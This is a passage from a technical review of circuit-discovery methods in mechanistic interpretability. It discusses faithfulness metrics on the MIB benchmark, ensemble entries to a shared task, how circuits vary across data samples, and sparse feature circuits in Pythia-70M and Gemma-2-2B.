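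If m(∅) is the metric with all 144 heads patched, the hand-found circuit has a faithfulness of 0.61 and the other heads have a faithfulness of −0.29. Leaving only the other heads unpatched therefore gives a worse result than patching all the heads, so the circuit's score doesn't mean that the other heads by themselves supply the missing 39%.

Patching pairs and groups of heads helps show how they depend on each other. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head had negative cross-interactions, as expected in a chain. Some backup heads showed the opposite pattern. Disabling the name movers raised the NIE of head 10.2 from 0.05 to 0.31 and that of head 11.2 from −0.36 to 0.24. But three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were disabled, so resembling a name mover is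 not good evidence that a head acts as a backup.

### A benchmark for circuits

Because hand-found circuits are scarce and imperfect, newer tests mostly measure faithfulness instead. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods on four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions.

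To avoid choosing one circuit size, they measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and combine the results into two scores:

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

Here k, the fraction of edges in the circuit, runs from 0 to 1. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that favour the right answer more strongly. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is lower for circuits that match the full model more closely, and 0 is best.

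A high CPR can mean that a circuit exaggerates the behaviour. EAP-IG, which averages gradients at points between the two prompts, has a CPR of 3.20 on IOI in Gemma-2-2B. The faithfulness of its circuits, averaged over circuit sizes, is therefore more than three times that of the full model, which is 1. Such circuits are useful for finding the edges that strengthen the behaviour, but they describe the whole model's behaviour poorly.

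Edin and colleagues object that CMD penalizes methods for correctly finding harmful edges, because including these edges lowers f. The objection holds only while the circuit lacks the helpful edges that offset the harmful ones. If helpful edges add 3 to the metric and harmful ones subtract 2, the full model scores 1. A circuit with only the helpful edges is off by 2, one with only the harmful edges is off by 3, and one with both matches the full model. CMD therefore penalizes a method for including harmful edges too early or too late relative to the helpful ones.

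CMD also gives little weight to small circuits, although these are the ones people can hope to understand. Circuits with less than 1% of the edges make up only a hundredth of the range of k, so a method whose circuits preserved nothing up to 1% and everything from 2% upwards would score about 0.015. A method whose circuits preserved nothing until they contained the whole model would score about 0.75, because the benchmark tests no sizes between 50% and 100%. Random circuits score 0.68 to 0.75.

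The table shows CMD for the few settings where exact edge patching was practical. The last column instead gives the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, for a specially trained model with a known circuit.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
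| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

The learned mask comes from training a weight for every edge to keep the model's behaviour while removing as many edges as possible.

Exact patching was the best method by a small margin on IOI in GPT-2 small, but it was far behind the gradient methods elsewhere. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they used fewer examples for exact patching, which is slow, and because it patches each edge separately, so it may not predict the effect of removing many edges together. However, the learned mask considers many edges at once, and it was not the best method either.

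Neither explanation fully accounts for the result on the known circuit. Using too few examples adds noise, which would move the score towards 0.5, but 0.28 is well below that. Reversing the ranking would have given 0.72, about as good as EAP. Interactions between edges could cause such a reversal, but so could a sign error in the scores. The result is therefore weak evidence that gradient estimates are better than the effects they approximate.

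Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs works best overall, but its advantage over EAP depends on the measure. Its CMD was better than EAP's in four of the 11 combinations of model and task, the same in four and worse in three. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports CPR for the same methods, and EAP-IG's was higher in all 11 combinations. Averaging gradients therefore seems to help more with finding edges that support the answer than with matching the full model's behaviour.

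Circuits made of whole components did much worse, with CMDs of 0.28 to 0.69 for attribution patching. This is partly because the benchmark, when measuring circuit size, counts keeping a component as keeping all its outgoing edges.

### New ways to combine and select edges

The shared task invited researchers to improve on these results, and three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes several ensembles. The most successful is a hybrid that averages the edge scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and a learned mask whose training starts from EAP-IG scores.

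The hybrid raised CPR on IOI from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43 in GPT-2 small, and from 1.63 to 1.88 in Qwen-2.5. It improved CMD by at most 0.01 over the best earlier method. The tests covered only three combinations of model and task, so we don't know whether the hybrid would help in the larger models.

Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they selected edges. They recalculated the scores on resampled prompts and removed edges whose scores were inconsistent in sign. They also reserved part of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and filled the rest with the edges whose scores were largest in absolute value. They replaced the usual greedy selection with integer linear programming, which searches for the best combination of edges under constraints.

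This entry matched or slightly improved on the best earlier CMD in several settings, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B its CMD was 0.45, against 0.09 for EAP. A third entry, which scores whole paths from input to output instead of edges, did well on IOI in GPT-2 small (0.02) but badly on it in Qwen-2.5 (0.57). The scores of 0.45 and 0.57 are clear exceptions to Arad and colleagues' description of all the submissions as comparable to or better than the strongest baselines.

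### How much a circuit changes with the data

A circuit can be faithful on one set of prompts, but repeating the search on another set can produce a different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measures this variation for EAP and related methods in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

In GPT-2 small, an edge's exact effect often varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. For EAP scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation made the scores more variable relative to their size.

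Averaging reduces this problem. If the standard deviation of an edge's score equals its mean, averaging over 100 independent prompt pairs gives a standard error of 10% of the mean. This is precise enough to separate an important edge from a negligible one, but not to decide between two edges with nearly equal scores at the cut-off. Circuits can therefore differ in which edges they include near the cut-off, even when the top scores are reliable.

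Méloux and colleagues compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. They repeated the search on bootstrap samples (drawn from the original prompts with replacement), newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's.

| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
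|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

If two circuits are the same size, an index of 0.561 means they share 72% of their edges, and an index of 0.79 means they share 88%.

Bootstrap samples unexpectedly gave less stable circuits than new datasets. In theory, average scores should differ about as much between two bootstrap samples as between two new datasets of the same size. The gap could come from different dataset sizes or from which tasks the averages include, since the paraphrasing experiment, for example, left out subject–verb agreement. The figures are therefore better evidence that circuits vary than of how the causes compare.

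Changing the method's settings had a larger effect in the instruction-tuned Llama model. Méloux and colleagues compared seven versions with a "median" circuit for each task, and some had an index below 0.1. These circuits were very small. On IOI, the median circuit had six edges and the most different one had nine, and they shared only one edge, which gives an index of 0.071. All seven IOI circuits also disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so the differences between them are little evidence about the stability of circuits that do reproduce the model's behaviour.

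The greater-than results are more informative. Six of the seven circuits had an error of 0.19 or 0.20, although one of them shared only three edges with the median circuit. This could mean that quite different circuits can each produce most of the model's predictions. Some of the difference between circuits is also expected, because some versions patched in values from a corrupted prompt and others used averages, so they did not all estimate the same effect.

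Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on at least 100 bootstrap samples and reporting how much the resulting circuits overlap. They tentatively suggest an average overlap index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They acknowledge that the index weights every edge equally, so a circuit with a stable core could still fall below this threshold. Reporting how often each edge appears would reveal such a core without requiring more searches.

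### Circuits made of learned features

Attention heads and neurons often take part in many unrelated behaviours, so even a stable circuit of them can be hard to interpret. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use learned features as components instead. They get these from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation x as

x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε.

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ is how strongly feature i is active. Only a few features are active at once. b is the same for every input, and ε is whatever the features don't reconstruct. The method treats each fᵢ and each ε as a component that a researcher can patch.

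Pythia-70M has six layers, with a separate autoencoder for each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual-stream state, plus one for the token vectors. Each autoencoder has 32,768 features, for a total of more than 600,000. Most are inactive on any given token, and a feature that is zero in both runs has no effect. But the six residual-stream autoencoders alone have about 420 active features per token, so a ten-token prompt would need more than 4,000 exact patches for them.

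The gradient estimates make the search practical. Marks and colleagues scored every feature, kept those whose average effect exceeded a threshold, and then scored the edges between them in a similar way. They checked the estimates against exact patches on 30 prompts. Ordinary attribution patching was accurate for most features and error terms but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Averaging ten gradients along each component's path made these estimates much better, so they used this method. The check covered one type of sentence, and they did not patch every feature in the final circuits.

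They tested the method on subject–verb agreement, using sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". About 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did in Gemma-2-2B. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 components in Pythia-70M and about 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B to account for half of it.

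This comparison favours the features in one respect, because an error term is an entire vector and can carry far more information than a neuron. Removing the error terms in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The faithfulness test also left out the first third of each circuit, because early features often respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words.

The circuits that the researchers interpreted in detail were smaller and less faithful. For subject-verb agreement across a phrase like "that the managers like", the circuit had 86 components in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B, with a faithfulness of 0.21 in both models. In each circuit, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect the end of the phrase and help carry the subject's number to the verb. These descriptions plausibly explain part of the mechanism, but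 about four fifths of the measured behaviour depends on components outside the circuits.

Marks and colleagues also tested whether people could use such circuits to change a model. They trained a classifier to tell nurses from professors using biographies in which gender perfectly predicted the profession. The classifier's circuit contained many features for gendered names and pronouns, and removing the features that a person judged irrelevant to the profession made the classifier generalize better. Here the scores only had to bring the right features to the person's attention, because the effect of removing them could be measured without the gradient estimates.
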